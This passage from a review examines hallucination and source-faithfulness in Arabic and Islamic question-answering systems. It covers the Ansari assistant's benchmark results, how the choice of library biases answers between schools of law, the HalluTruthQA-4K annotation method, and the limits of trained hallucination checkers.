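A model can retrieve the right passage and still not follow it. Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli had another model judge whether the retrieved passages fully supported each answer, and it found full support for 80.4% of answers with simple retrieval and 81.6% with the full system. Extra searching made many more answers correct but barely changed how closely they followed the evidence. Another table in the same paper gives only 62.5% for the full system. An unsupported statement can still be true, but a reader can't confirm it by checking the source.

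*Grounding Arabic LLMs in the Doha Historical Dictionary* (2026) describes such errors in answers to questions about words in the Qur'an and hadith. In one case, Fanar named two sources for a word when only one was correct. In another, an ambiguous dictionary entry led it to add a definition that didn't belong with the rest. Models also gave source details for other words, or explained a phrase they hadn't been asked about.

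Ansari, the assistant that Kadous and colleagues developed, has handled more than 140,000 conversations since 2023. It searches the Qur'an, hadith collections, commentaries and a roughly 18,000-page encyclopedia of Islamic law. It is instructed to cite only what it finds. Elmahjub and colleagues, who did not develop Ansari, ran their test of seven schools of law on it.

| System | Correct | Hallucination | Declined | False premises accepted |
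|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, with retrieval | 64.5% | 21.4% | 0.4% | 2 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 67.7% | 21.3% | 0.1% | 9 of 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 19.2% | 3.7% | 4 of 51 |

Even with its library, Ansari invented things as often as GPT-5 did without looking anything up. This is most likely because the test asks about particular pages of old law books, and an encyclopedia that summarises the law won't contain most of them. The result doesn't show whether retrieval helped, because Ansari was using Gemini 3.1 Pro and nobody ran that model on the test without Ansari's library.

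The very low share of declined questions is a bigger concern. An assistant that relied only on retrieved text should have declined whenever that text lacked the answer, but Ansari nearly always answered. A written instruction to stay within the sources evidently isn't enough to make an assistant do so. Ansari did better at rejecting false premises, probably because a search quickly reveals which school a famous book belongs to, but it beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only two questions.

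Kadous and colleagues also report no hallucinations in 34 answers that people rated during Ramadan. A sample this small is compatible with a true hallucination rate of up to about 8%. Users have complained of wrong answers and endless loops, and the assistant once gave the previous year's dates for Ramadan.

### Who chooses the library

With retrieval, an answer depends less on the training text and more on which documents someone selected. Ansari's instructions describe it as an assistant in the Sunni tradition, and a test found that it leaned toward the Shafi'i school. FARSIQA's library includes WikiShia and several other Shi'i encyclopedias. The two systems could quote their sources accurately and still disagree on whether a widow inherits part of her husband's farm. A user who doesn't know which library a system uses can't tell which families its answer applies to.

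Naming the school of Islamic law in a question helps only if the model follows that school. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) lists rulings from the wrong school among models' recurring errors, even when the question specifies a school. The best model answered 76.7% of questions comparing schools correctly, its lowest score on any type of legal question.

Retrieval also does little to correct a skewed default. A search for "Indian wedding" returns the passages that are most common in the library or most similar to the query, and these may well describe a Hindu ceremony. If a community passes on its rites orally, there may be no passage to find. All the retrieval systems described here deal with Islam, which has large digital libraries in Arabic and Persian. Hasan and colleagues gave models passages on Bengali culture, but their results are hard to use because there was probably a fault in the judging.

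### Checking a finished answer

A checker looks for errors in an answer that a model has already written. To train and test checkers, *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) provides 4,000 Arabic questions on Islam, history, science and geography, with an answer to each from Fanar-1-9B.

One question asks which chapter of the Qur'an has two places where the reader should prostrate. Fanar answered that it was *al-Hajj*, verses 18 and 29. An expert processed the answer in four steps:

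1. Label the answer as a hallucination, because it contains at least one false claim.
2. Mark the shortest piece of text that contains the error, here the number 29.
3. Explain the error, which is that the second place is verse 77.
4. Supply the verified answer, together with five plausible wrong ones.

Other reviewers then checked the expert's work, and their agreement on the label was very high, at 0.92 after correcting for chance. The verified answer in this example is still open to some dispute, because it follows the Shafi'i and Hanbali view, while Hanafi and Maliki jurists traditionally count only verse 18 as a place of prostration in this chapter.

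Fanar's answers about Islam contained an error 49.7% of the time, compared with 35.3% for history. In science, 92.6% of the marked errors were factual mistakes, such as a wrong number or name, while in answers about Islam, 60.9% involved faulty evidence, which includes unsupported claims and references to the wrong verse or book. This fits the earlier finding that models misattribute religious texts more often than they invent them, and suggests that a checker for religious answers needs access to the sources.

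Errors appeared in 20% of answers with five words or fewer, compared with 59% of those with 16 to 30 words. A longer answer makes more claims, any of which can be wrong. Asking for short answers may therefore be an easy way to reduce errors, although Bekhouche and colleagues didn't test this, and the short answers may have been to easier questions.

In *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering*, Ziani (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 12B to do two of these steps. The system labels an answer as hallucinated or not, then picks the verified answer from the six options.

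| System | Correct label | Score for choosing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 89.5% |
| Fanar 9B, judging its own answers | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| SILMA | 73.7% | 64.1% |

Fanar's score in the last column isn't strictly comparable with the other models' scores, which come from a somewhat different measure. But Fanar identified most of the errors in its own answers, which supports the idea that a model can store a fact that it fails to produce when asked.

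The trained system's scores may be too high. Ziani lists 600 questions from this benchmark in the training data and describes a test set also of 600. If these are the same questions, the system was trained on the answers. The larger release sets aside 400 Islamic questions for testing, so the scores may come from those instead, but the paper doesn't make clear which questions were used.

A label accuracy of 93.5% is also less useful when errors are rare. Suppose a checker correctly labels 93.5% of both true and false answers. If 500 of 1,000 answers are false, it flags about 468 false answers and about 33 true ones. If only 50 are false, it flags about 47 false answers and about 62 true ones, so most of its warnings are mistaken. Fanar makes errors in about half of its answers on Islam, but a stronger model answering common questions would be closer to the second case.

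### Flagged but not corrected

A system can detect an error without knowing the correct answer. When asked which of the Prophet's companions died last, Fanar answered Anas ibn Malik, while the reference answer is Abu al-Tufayl. The trained system correctly labelled Fanar's answer a hallucination, but then chose the option that named Anas ibn Malik. Ziani suggests that the wording of the original answer pulls the system toward the most similar option. Software could prevent this contradiction by excluding any option that repeats a rejected claim, but the system would still have to choose among the others.

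Some false attributions got past the checker. In one, Fanar credited a prayer to the prophet Hud, but the speaker in Qur'an 7:89 is Shu'ayb. Both are prophets whose peoples rejected them, so the answer sounds right. In another case, the marking seems too strict. The reference answer for the verse that makes fasting obligatory was 2:183, but Fanar gave 2:185, which also commands fasting in Ramadan. The checker accepted this answer, and the benchmark counted it as a missed error.

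In real use, a corrector would not be given a list of options that includes the right answer. It would have to find the answer itself, presumably by retrieval, and would be limited by what its sources contain. All the answers also came from one model, Fanar, so a checker may partly learn patterns specific to Fanar and do worse on other chatbots.

### Combining the measures

If a user asks for a description of a wedding in Odisha, a request for variety could lead the model to write about a tribal community instead of another General-caste couple. Retrieval could then supply the community's real name and customs, and a checker could flag any rite not found in the sources. The order matters because a search run first, on the words "wedding in Odisha", might return only the most common kind of wedding and leave the model little else to work with.

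The tests described here don't examine this combination. *WorldView-Bench* counts cultures without checking facts, and the retrieval tests, which do check facts, don't count which communities appear. Seth and colleagues did both for the Indian stories by comparing the groups with the census and looking up the caste names. Researchers could repeat that test on a current model, applying each measure in turn, to see whether a fairer mix of communities comes with more or fewer invented names.
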